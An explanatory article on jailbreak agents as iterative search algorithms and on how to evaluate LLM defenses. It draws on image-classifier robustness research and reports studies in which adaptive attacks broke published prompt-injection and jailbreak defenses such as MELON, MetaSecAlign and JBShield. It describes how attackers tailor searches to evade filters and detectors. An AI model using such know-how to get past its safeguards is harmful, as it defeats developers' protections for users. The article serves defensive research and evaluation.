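# Adaptive jailbreak agents as search algorithms, and how to evaluate defenses against them

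## What is a jailbreak agent, and in what two senses can an attack be adaptive?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests, including requests for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Users wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. A jailbreak agent is a program that automates this work, usually with a language model of its own. It sends an input to the model under attack, reads the reply and changes tactics until it succeeds or runs out of budget (its limit on queries, computation, money or time). Developers and outside researchers also run these agents, so that weaknesses can be found and fixed before a model is released.

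Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injections, in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user's intent. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the user is the attacker in a jailbreak, while in an indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. NIST also classes some attacks by the user as "direct" prompt injections, so the term "prompt injection" alone does not always identify the attacker. The harms tend to differ too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks as aimed mostly at generally harmful content and injections as aimed at particular people, whose files a hijacked assistant might delete or whose private data it might leak. The two are much alike as search problems, and Nasr and colleagues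 used the same families of attack on both.

### What the attacker is up against

The model is only one part of the target. It learns to refuse during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on examples and human feedback. A company that hosts the model on its own servers can also add filters that screen what the user sends and what the model writes. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts defenses by the stage at which they act: on the incoming text, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's words), in the model's training, during the generation of a reply, and on the finished reply. NIST adds monitoring, in which a provider logs activity and can ban users whose intentions look malicious or cap the number of queries anyone may make.

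A successful input has to get past the input filter, the trained refusals and the output filter in one attempt. A block at any of the three may return the same stock refusal, so the attacker often cannot tell which layer was responsible. Monitoring works across attempts. An agent that fails forty times leaves forty log entries and may lose its account before it can try again. A test on a bare model leaves out the filters and monitoring, which is one reason its score can differ from the full product's.

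### From harmful requests to a success rate

Researchers need a common list of harmful requests and a common way of scoring the replies to compare attacks or defenses, and early work had neither. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. It also showed that one neglected setting, the number of tokens (word fragments) the target may write before its reply is scored, could change measured attack success by up to 30%.

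Their benchmark, HarmBench, contains 510 "behaviors", each a thing that a model ought not to do: 400 in text alone and 110 that involve an image. A hundred of them serve for development and 410 for testing, and the rules forbid tuning an attack or a defense on the test portion. An evaluation runs in three steps. First the attack method turns each behavior into one or more test cases, meaning finished inputs. Then the target answers each of them, up to 512 tokens, always taking the likeliest next token so that chance plays no part. Finally a classifier marks each answer 1 if it exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not. For a behavior $y$, an attack method $g$, a target $f$ and test cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the attack success rate (ASR) is

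$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's answer, up to $T$ tokens long, and $c$ is the classifier's mark.

The classifier here is the judge, the general term for the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a successful attack. The judge compares the reply with the original harmful request rather than the disguised input because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. HarmBench's judge, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, counts any clear attempt at the behavior as a success, even a malicious program full of bugs. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate whether a model complies from how competent it is. A high ASR on HarmBench therefore does not show that anyone received usable help.

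Judges also make mistakes, and their error rate can vary by target. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used GPT-4 as a judge and found that around 20% of its positive verdicts looked wrong on one target, against under 5% on the others. The research organization FAR.AI built a stricter judge, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It counts an attack as successful only if three automated scores all clear a threshold: how far the reply complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. On 600 replies that people had also labeled, it agreed with the human verdict 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so it tends to make targets look safer than they are.

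Attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the denominator. HarmBench's formula divides by the number of test cases, which suits an attack that produces a batch of inputs and submits them. An agent instead makes repeated attempts at one request and stops at the first success. If it succeeds on the 20th attempt at each of 100 requests, its success rate is 5% of attempts but 100% of requests. ASR for agents is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds within a stated budget. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) count this way in *MT-JailBench*, which compares conversational attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviors, and find that the ranking of the attacks changes with the budget and the judge.

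### The search loop

Most automated attacks repeat one cycle. The attacker proposes an input, observes the reply, scores it, updates its plan and goes round again. Nasr and colleagues find this structure in attacks that follow gradients, in attacks that train a model by reinforcement learning, in evolutionary search, and in the work of human testers. Zhang and colleagues break the cycle for a conversation into four operations at each turn $t$, which in simplified notation are:

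$$m_t = \mathrm{Generate}(\pi, y, h_{t-1}, s_{1:t-1}) \qquad r_t = \mathrm{Target}(h_{t-1}, m_t)$$

$$s_t = \mathrm{Evaluate}(y, r_t) \qquad a_t = \mathrm{Control}(s_t, h_t)$$

The generator produces a message $m_t$ from a general strategy $\pi$, the harmful behavior $y$ that the attacker wants, the conversation so far $h_{t-1}$, and the earlier scores $s_{1:t-1}$. The target replies with $r_t$. The evaluator gives that reply a score $s_t$, and the controller picks an action $a_t$: continue to the next turn, retry the current one, restart from an earlier point, or stop.

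In a hypothetical example, an agent has one harmful request, two tactics (A and B), and a budget of 20 queries. Its evaluator scores replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as success.

1. The agent tries tactic A. The target refuses, the reply scores 1, and the controller orders a retry.
2. The agent sends a reworked version of A. The refusal is nearly identical and scores 1 again. The controller gives up on A and opens a fresh conversation.
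3. The agent tries tactic B. The target engages with the subject but leaves out everything of substance. The score is 4, and the controller keeps the conversation going.
4. The agent builds on that partial answer and meets a stock refusal, which scores 1. It cannot see whether the model declined or an output filter stepped in. The controller rolls the conversation back to the end of step 3.
5. The agent sends a revised message from there. The reply scores 10, and the search stops with 15 queries unspent.

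A fixed test set containing the opening moves of both tactics would have recorded two failed attacks. No fixed test set could have included the input that worked at step 5, because the agent built it from the target's reply at step 3.

The evaluator that guides the search can be different from the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. There is good reason to separate them, because a search optimizes the evaluator's score, errors included. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that reported success on the same metric their attack had optimized, and Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

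### What the attacker can see

The quality of the feedback depends on access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

| Access | What the attacker sees | How a search can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the weights ("white box") | The model's parameters, internal states and gradients | Calculate which small changes to the input look likeliest to bring about the wanted reply |
| Output scores ("black box with logits") | The reply, with the model's probabilities for possible tokens | Try a change and keep it if the wanted reply becomes more probable |
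| Text only | The finished reply | Have a judge convert each reply into a score |

A search with more access to the model can still need many queries. The best-known white-box attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to propose replacements for individual tokens in a string attached to the request. Nasr and colleagues report that optimizing a 20-token string takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries. The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues needs only output scores and runs for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts. Agents that converse in ordinary language need only text, as do most published jailbreaks now, according to Xu and colleagues. Providers can also choose what to reveal, and NIST lists withholding token probabilities among the available defenses.

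These levels describe access to the model. The attacker's knowledge of the filters and detectors around the model is separate, and the field's vocabulary for that knowledge is confusing.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

An attack is sometimes called adaptive because it uses the target's replies during a run to choose its next input. Such an attack is response-adaptive. FAR.AI's distinction between static and dynamic attacks concerns this sense of the word. Timm and colleagues call an attack dynamic if it searches iteratively against the live target, using either its replies or its internals. An attack is static if a language model rewrites a request once without seeing the target's answer, or if someone scripted the later messages of a conversation in advance. Their leaderboard covers only static attacks because of cost.

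Elsewhere, "adaptive" describes how an attack was designed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, uses the word for attacks "specifically designed to target a given defense". Such attacks are defense-adaptive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker builds the attack after the defender has completely specified the defense, and knows how the defense works. If the defender later modifies it, an adaptive attack has to take the new version into account.

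GCG is adaptive in one sense but not the other. Timm and colleagues call it genuinely dynamic because every step depends on the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who follow Tramèr's definition, list it among "fixed" attacks that are not adaptive, because its procedure is the same whatever defense surrounds the model. A defense paper that runs GCG unmodified and reports robustness to "adaptive attacks" has tested only the first kind of adaptivity. Nasr and colleagues complain that defense papers commonly do this when they go beyond fixed prompts at all.

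The gap matters because a search optimizes only the objective it is given. GCG's objective is the probability that the model will begin a particular compliant reply. If a separate detector also screens the input, that objective doesn't account for it, so the search can settle on inputs that would fool the model but that the detector always catches, and more iterations may not help. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) adapts GCG to one such detector, JBShield, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal representations. The attacker knows the detector's calibration data and thresholds, and rewrites GCG's objective to evade the detector while still drawing out the harmful reply. This attack is adaptive in both senses. When the study turns to a replacement detector, it gives the attacker a new set of facts about that detector.

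Conversely, an attack can be designed for its target without using the target's replies during the run. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a template for any harmful request and adjusted it in advance against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without further search, it succeeded on all 50 of their test requests for that model and on none for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. This example fits slightly imperfectly because they used the target's output scores to adapt the template before the run began. Their work on Claude models provides a clearer example. For these models, which did not reveal token probabilities, they switched to a method that exploits a feature of the interface and needs no iterative search.

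An attack can take skill to design without being adaptive. FAR.AI had an experienced tester assemble 500 attack variants by judgment, and these did far better than random combinations. But the tester did not tailor them to any particular model, and they did not change in response to replies, so they were adaptive in neither sense.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks, in their sense, cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own tuning. Nasr and colleagues later attacked MELON, a defense against prompt injection, using a search in which a language model proposes the changes. The attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when they simulated an attacker with full knowledge of how MELON works. Both versions of the attack responded to the target, but with the added knowledge, the language model also did some of the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues thought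 only people could do.

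## What did research on image classifiers learn about testing defenses?

Researchers first worked out how to test defenses on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" and "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Often a person cannot see the change. In a common test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, the attacker may shift each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. At each step the attack computes which small change to the picture $x$ would raise the loss fastest, moves that way by a step size $\alpha$, and pulls the picture back inside the permitted limit if it has strayed:

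$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y)\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $y$ the correct class.

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under attack. For $n$ pictures and a limit $\epsilon$, its true value is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|x'-x_i\|\le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

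so a picture counts only if no permitted change fools the classifier. Nobody can try every permitted change, and researchers use the worst one their attack found instead. A weak attack misses adversarial examples, which makes the measured figure too high. It can't make the figure too low. A high score may therefore mean a robust classifier or a bad attack.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 many attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its design but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed even against the unaware attacker, because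 the original tests had used weak attacks. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One detector was a second neural network, trained to tell altered pictures from natural ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate against an attacker unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", and ran their usual search on the combined function. The search succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

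Another detector was harder to beat. It ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. When Carlini and Wagner tried the same merging trick, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. They could have stopped there and reported a partly robust defense, but they looked into the failure and found that their new objective varied over several orders of magnitude, which gradient search handles badly. They replaced it with the average loss over several fixed copies of the randomized network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The defense still forced changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, although the changes remained invisible to people, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

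Combining detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on combinations of defenses, including some that seemed to complement each other, and finds that the combinations were not significantly more resilient than the individual defenses.

### How a defense can stop the search and keep the weakness

A defense can defeat a gradient search by making the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

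A toy classifier with a single pixel shows the effect. The pixel starts at $x = 0$, the attacker may move it by up to 1 in either direction, and the classifier errs whenever the loss $L(x) = x - 0.6$ is positive. The gradient is 1 everywhere, so a search that follows it in steps of 0.1 moves right and succeeds on the seventh step.

- **Flat loss.** The defender now rounds the pixel down to the nearest quarter before classifying it. The loss turns into a staircase, and the gradient on each stair is zero. The search never leaves $x = 0$, and the defender records a success. Yet every value from 0.75 to 1 still fools the classifier. A random guess lands there one time in eight, and twenty guesses find it with probability $1 - (7/8)^{20}$, or about 93%.
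- **Noisy loss.** Suppose the defender adds a fine ripple instead, so that $L(x) = x - 0.6 + 0.02\sin(200x)$. The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.02, but its slope swings between −4 and 4 and swamps the underlying slope of 1. A search with very small steps climbs to the first crest, near $x = 0.009$, and stops. Averaging the gradient over a wider stretch cancels the ripple and points the search to the right again.

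Real defenses did the same things, sometimes by accident. "Thermometer encoding" turned each color value into a string of zeros and ones, which changes in steps rather than smoothly. Combined with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when running the classifier but replaced it with a smooth function when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust, because it had trained against an attack that the encoding had severely weakened.

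A different defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack. They had dismissed a stronger attack, which would cover many more random settings, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random settings and reduced accuracy to zero. In a third group of defenses, the input passes through a long chain of computations before it reaches the classifier, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows extremely large as it is calculated back through that chain.

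*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their robustness claims.

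### Thirteen defenses that fell to better attacks

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defense papers in 2017 included an attack designed for the defense, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then picked thirteen peer-reviewed defenses from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the papers to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample.

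Some of those authors had reused an attack built for an earlier defense, and others had run a suitable search for too few steps. The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network, which makes the loss jump like the ripple in the toy example. Its authors ran the attack for 20 to 40 steps and reported 50% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

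The subtler failures came from the objective the attack optimized. One defense gave each class its own detector and accepted a picture only if the detector for the predicted class approved it. The paper that proposed the defense tested it with an attack designed specifically for it, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to hold. But the attack was set up to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, although fooling one was enough, so it wasted part of the small change it was allowed to make to the picture. Targeting one class at a time cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. The original test of another defense used an attack that combined four goals into one loss. Tramèr and colleagues replaced it with a simple search along the line between the original picture and a confidently misclassified one, and accuracy fell to zero.

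The researchers' attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. The researchers also warned against turning these attacks into templates, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

### Checking the attack

An attack can fail because the defense is strong or because the attack is weak, so testers need a way to tell which. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects checks for this purpose. Most of them rely on the fact that some attackers can do everything that others can do and more.

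| What a sound attack should show | Why |
|---|---|
| With no limit on the changes, it always succeeds | The attacker can swap in a real picture of another class |
| A higher limit never lowers its success | Every change that was allowed before is still allowed |
| Many steps do better than one | A search that takes many steps can correct its course |
| Full access to the model does better than limited access | An attacker with full access can ignore the extra information |
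| Random guessing finds nothing that the gradient search missed | If it does, the gradient is misleading the search |
| Doubling the number of steps does not raise success | If it does, the search stopped too early |
| It succeeds once the defense is removed | If it fails there too, the fault probably lies in the attack |

One of the thirteen defenses illustrates such a check. The paper introducing it plotted accuracy against the size of the permitted change and cited the falling curve as evidence that the gradients were sound. But accuracy was still near 40% at a limit of 0.5, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1. At that limit an attacker can turn any picture plain gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to numerically unstable logarithms in the code. After removing them and improving the attack, they cut accuracy at a much smaller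 limit from the reported 57% to below 5%.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks picture by picture. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on pictures 1 to 50 out of 100, and a second on pictures 41 to 90. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each picture, and so fool the classifier on pictures 1 to 90, which means its robust accuracy is at most 10%.

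They describe their list as neither necessary nor sufficient. Adversarial training, among the strongest defenses of the time, did not meet every item on it, and a useless defense might meet them all. The checks catch faulty attacks, but an attack can pass them all even when a better one exists that nobody has found.

### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noticed that even papers trying to follow this advice could evaluate defenses incorrectly. They designed AutoAttack to require no tuning by its user. It runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts the defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point found so far. The third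 looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so a spoiled gradient does not affect it.

One of the PGD versions also has a new loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can go flat when a classifier is extremely confident: the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single decision. Croce and Hein's alternative is

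$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any other class, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, the self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy measured 79.7% robust accuracy. With a version of the new loss aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, it measured 41.2%.

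Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without random components, all from recent defense papers. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the other classifier, its figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one. The robust accuracy of the best-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell only from 47% to 44%, which is some evidence that its earlier testing had been sound.

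AutoAttack became the common test for defenses. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed more than 120 defended models by 2022. The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, meaning the lowest that any credible attack has established. Researchers still use AutoAttack, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites both it and the 2019 checklist to justify its testing method.

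But a fixed suite can't adjust to a defense that its designers did not foresee. AutoAttack reduced a k-Winners-Take-All classifier's accuracy to 18.5%, compared with the reported 52.4%, but the custom attack reduced it to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack only partly broke two of the four defenses that both teams had tested, while their own attacks broke those two completely. It also could not run directly on many of the thirteen defenses, such as those that reject suspicious inputs. These limits are consistent with Croce and Hein's proposal to use it as a minimum test for new defenses.

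### What carries over to language models

In any search, a more powerful attacker should do at least as well as a weaker one, because it can ignore its advantage. A jailbreak agent with twice the budget can leave the extra queries unused, and one that knows how a filter works can disregard that knowledge. If either does worse than its weaker counterpart by more than chance would explain, the tester should suspect a fault in the agent. Other parts of the image work depend on conditions that language models do not meet. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for earlier systems.

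The first difficulty is defining a successful attack. An image classifier is wrong when its answer differs from the label, but harmfulness has no such label, so the result depends on the judge that decides which replies are harmful. If the defense's output filter resembles the judge, it will block the same replies that the judge would have marked as harmful. The defense may then get a near-perfect score even though harmful replies that both the filter and the judge miss still get through.

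Jailbreak attackers also have no natural limit. Small changes to a picture made a convenient test because they don't change its true class. A language model should withhold dangerous instructions however the user phrases the request, so researchers usually allow any input. They therefore lose the most useful check from image research, which is that an unlimited attacker must always beat the classifier. A language model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, though it would be useless. A tester who sees a 0% success rate therefore cannot reject it by logic alone, as Tramèr and colleagues could reject the 40% at a limit of 0.5.

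Searching for attacks is harder with language models than with image classifiers because text is discrete. An attacker can move a color value slightly in the direction of the gradient but can only swap a word for another word. According to Carlini and colleagues, a gradient attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier generally converges within 1,000 steps. GCG, its counterpart for language models, needs about 256,000 queries, and Rando and colleagues describe such methods as close to random search. They wrote that people still found stronger jailbreaks than automated methods did. Defenders therefore had no equivalent of PGD, an attack that takes little compute and whose failure would be some evidence that a defense works. It is also hard to compare results over time because companies update their models without notice and surround them with filters that outsiders can't inspect.

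One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that the image problem was always artificial, and that the field has only now begun to study realistic attackers. Another is that jailbreaks may be the easier problem, since a classifier must still recognize cats while a language model need only never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes "never" hard to define or test. A third objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They answer that average behavior has improved but worst-case behavior has barely changed. They would like more work on narrow, formally defined problems where progress is measurable, as small pixel changes once were for image classifiers.

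Research on image classifiers gives some reason to agree with them about the worst case, because its defenses also looked strong until someone tested those defenses with careful attacks. Something similar has since happened with language-model defenses, twelve of which Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025.

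## How far does measured robustness fall when the attacker adapts?

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, using the methods they thought most likely to work against each one. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The paper came out in October 2025 and later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

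### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The defenses belong to four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a system prompt that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
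- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text before or after it passes through the model.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten defenses against prompt injections. They used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was GCG, which they ran only on RPO. The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write attacks. For each test case, the model ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and training then shifted its weights toward whatever scored well. The search attack kept a pool of past attempts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve on some of them. A second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after 800 queries. The human attacks came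 from more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defenses were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does simulated office work with messages and files that an attacker may have tampered with. Software checks whether the assistant carried out the attacker's instruction. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's fixed attack template for seven defenses and two underlying models.

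| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed template | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
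| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense tested with it on that model would have appeared perfectly robust. The search succeeded on GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases without a defense and in 47% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting made attacks harder to find within 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would close most of this gap. PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the assistant then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

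MetaSecAlign, a fine-tuned model and the eighth defense on AgentDojo, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the search raised it to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for GCG, and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel was harder to attack because the attacker had to pass the hidden check and also make the model do a different task from the one it was given. The model still did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

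These numbers can't be used to rank the defenses, as Nasr and colleagues warn. They tested each defense on the benchmark from its original paper and chose the attacks separately for each one, so the 98% for RPO and the 71% for PIGuard come from different tasks, models and attackers.

### What the attacker gains from knowing the defense

One of the twelve cases, the attack on the MELON defense, separates the effect of knowing the defense from the effect of adapting to replies. The attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew MELON's design. MELON runs the assistant twice, once on the user's real request and once on a harmless request to summarize the material the assistant has read. It flags any action the assistant takes both times, because the instruction for that action probably came from the material.

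With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, AgentDojo's fixed template got past MELON in 23% of cases. The uninformed search, which adapted only to replies, got past it in 76%, because some of its inputs happened to trigger the action only in the first run. The informed search knew MELON's design and could look for such inputs deliberately, which raised the rate to 95%. With no defense in place, the search succeeded every time.

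This comparison covers only one defense on one model, and the other experiments do not allow the same comparison. The reinforcement-learning attacker always received the methods section of the paper whose defense it was attacking, and the search attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score.

### What the attacker gains from the replies

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) studied attackers that adapt to the defender's replies. They built 21 scenarios in which a model has a job, such as reviewing code or answering support tickets, and the attacker controls part of what the model reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender, and every pairing ran five times per scenario, for 945 contests in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started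 afresh each round.

| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 as defender | GPT-5.4 as defender | Gemini 2.5 Pro as defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives slightly higher figures after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a test that stopped after one round would have missed nearly every failure.

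The rise could come simply from having more tries, though, since even an attacker that learned nothing would sometimes get lucky in 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues checked this on three scenarios by giving a second attacker the same 15 tries but hiding its earlier attempts and the replies. The attacker with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests and the attacker without it in none. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference. The benefit depended heavily on the attacking model, with Opus 4.6 accounting for 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 for only two.

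In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had a language model attack one of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models with a fixed number of queries. The attacker succeeded more often when it made the queries in sequence and could learn from each one than when it made them independently, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

Memory on the defender's side has the opposite effect. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender forgot each round and in 17 of 54 when it remembered. When the researchers also told the attacker that the defender would remember, attacks succeeded in only 8 of 54. By the checks from image research, that drop suggests the new instructions were bad, though the difference between 17 and 8 is small enough that chance might explain it.

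Jain and colleagues also turned adaptive attacks into fixed ones by replaying the inputs from 62 successful contests. The replays worked in 67% of trials against the original target, but in only 12% against the other two models. Sequences found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A benchmark made of past successes can therefore make a new model look much safer than it is, even if every attack in it once worked on a strong model.

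### The gap in later defense studies

Researchers proposing new defenses have begun to measure this gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defenses on AgentDojo with fixed attacks and with six adaptive ones, and recorded the most successful attack of each type. The average attack success rate across the defenses rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

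Those gaps are much smaller than the ones Nasr and colleagues found, and they may still be overestimates. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Because the adaptive attacks were resource-intensive, He and colleagues ran them on only 40 cases, chosen from those where the target was vulnerable. Some of the increase may come from this choice of cases.

He and colleagues attribute the failures to what the defenses check. Most check whether text resembles a known attack, and the attacker can rewrite the text. Their own defense, RETA, trains the assistant to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. A second model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for variety as well as success. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA in fewer than 10% of cases, and the averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested.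 With 40 cases per attack, those averages amount to 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials. An attacker who tried all six methods could succeed more often than with any one of them. If every success were on a different case, the rates would be 17.5% and 22.5%.

JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from a model's internal representations, shows how a defense can pass an adaptive test and still be weak. Its designers tested it against a version of GCG with an objective modified to evade the detector, and they reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* describes three successive attempts at a better objective, each correcting a weakness in the last. The final version succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations of the detector, with a high of 53.4%. JBShield also has a second component meant to neutralize the attacks it detects, and the attack succeeded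 up to 30.7% of the time against the complete system.

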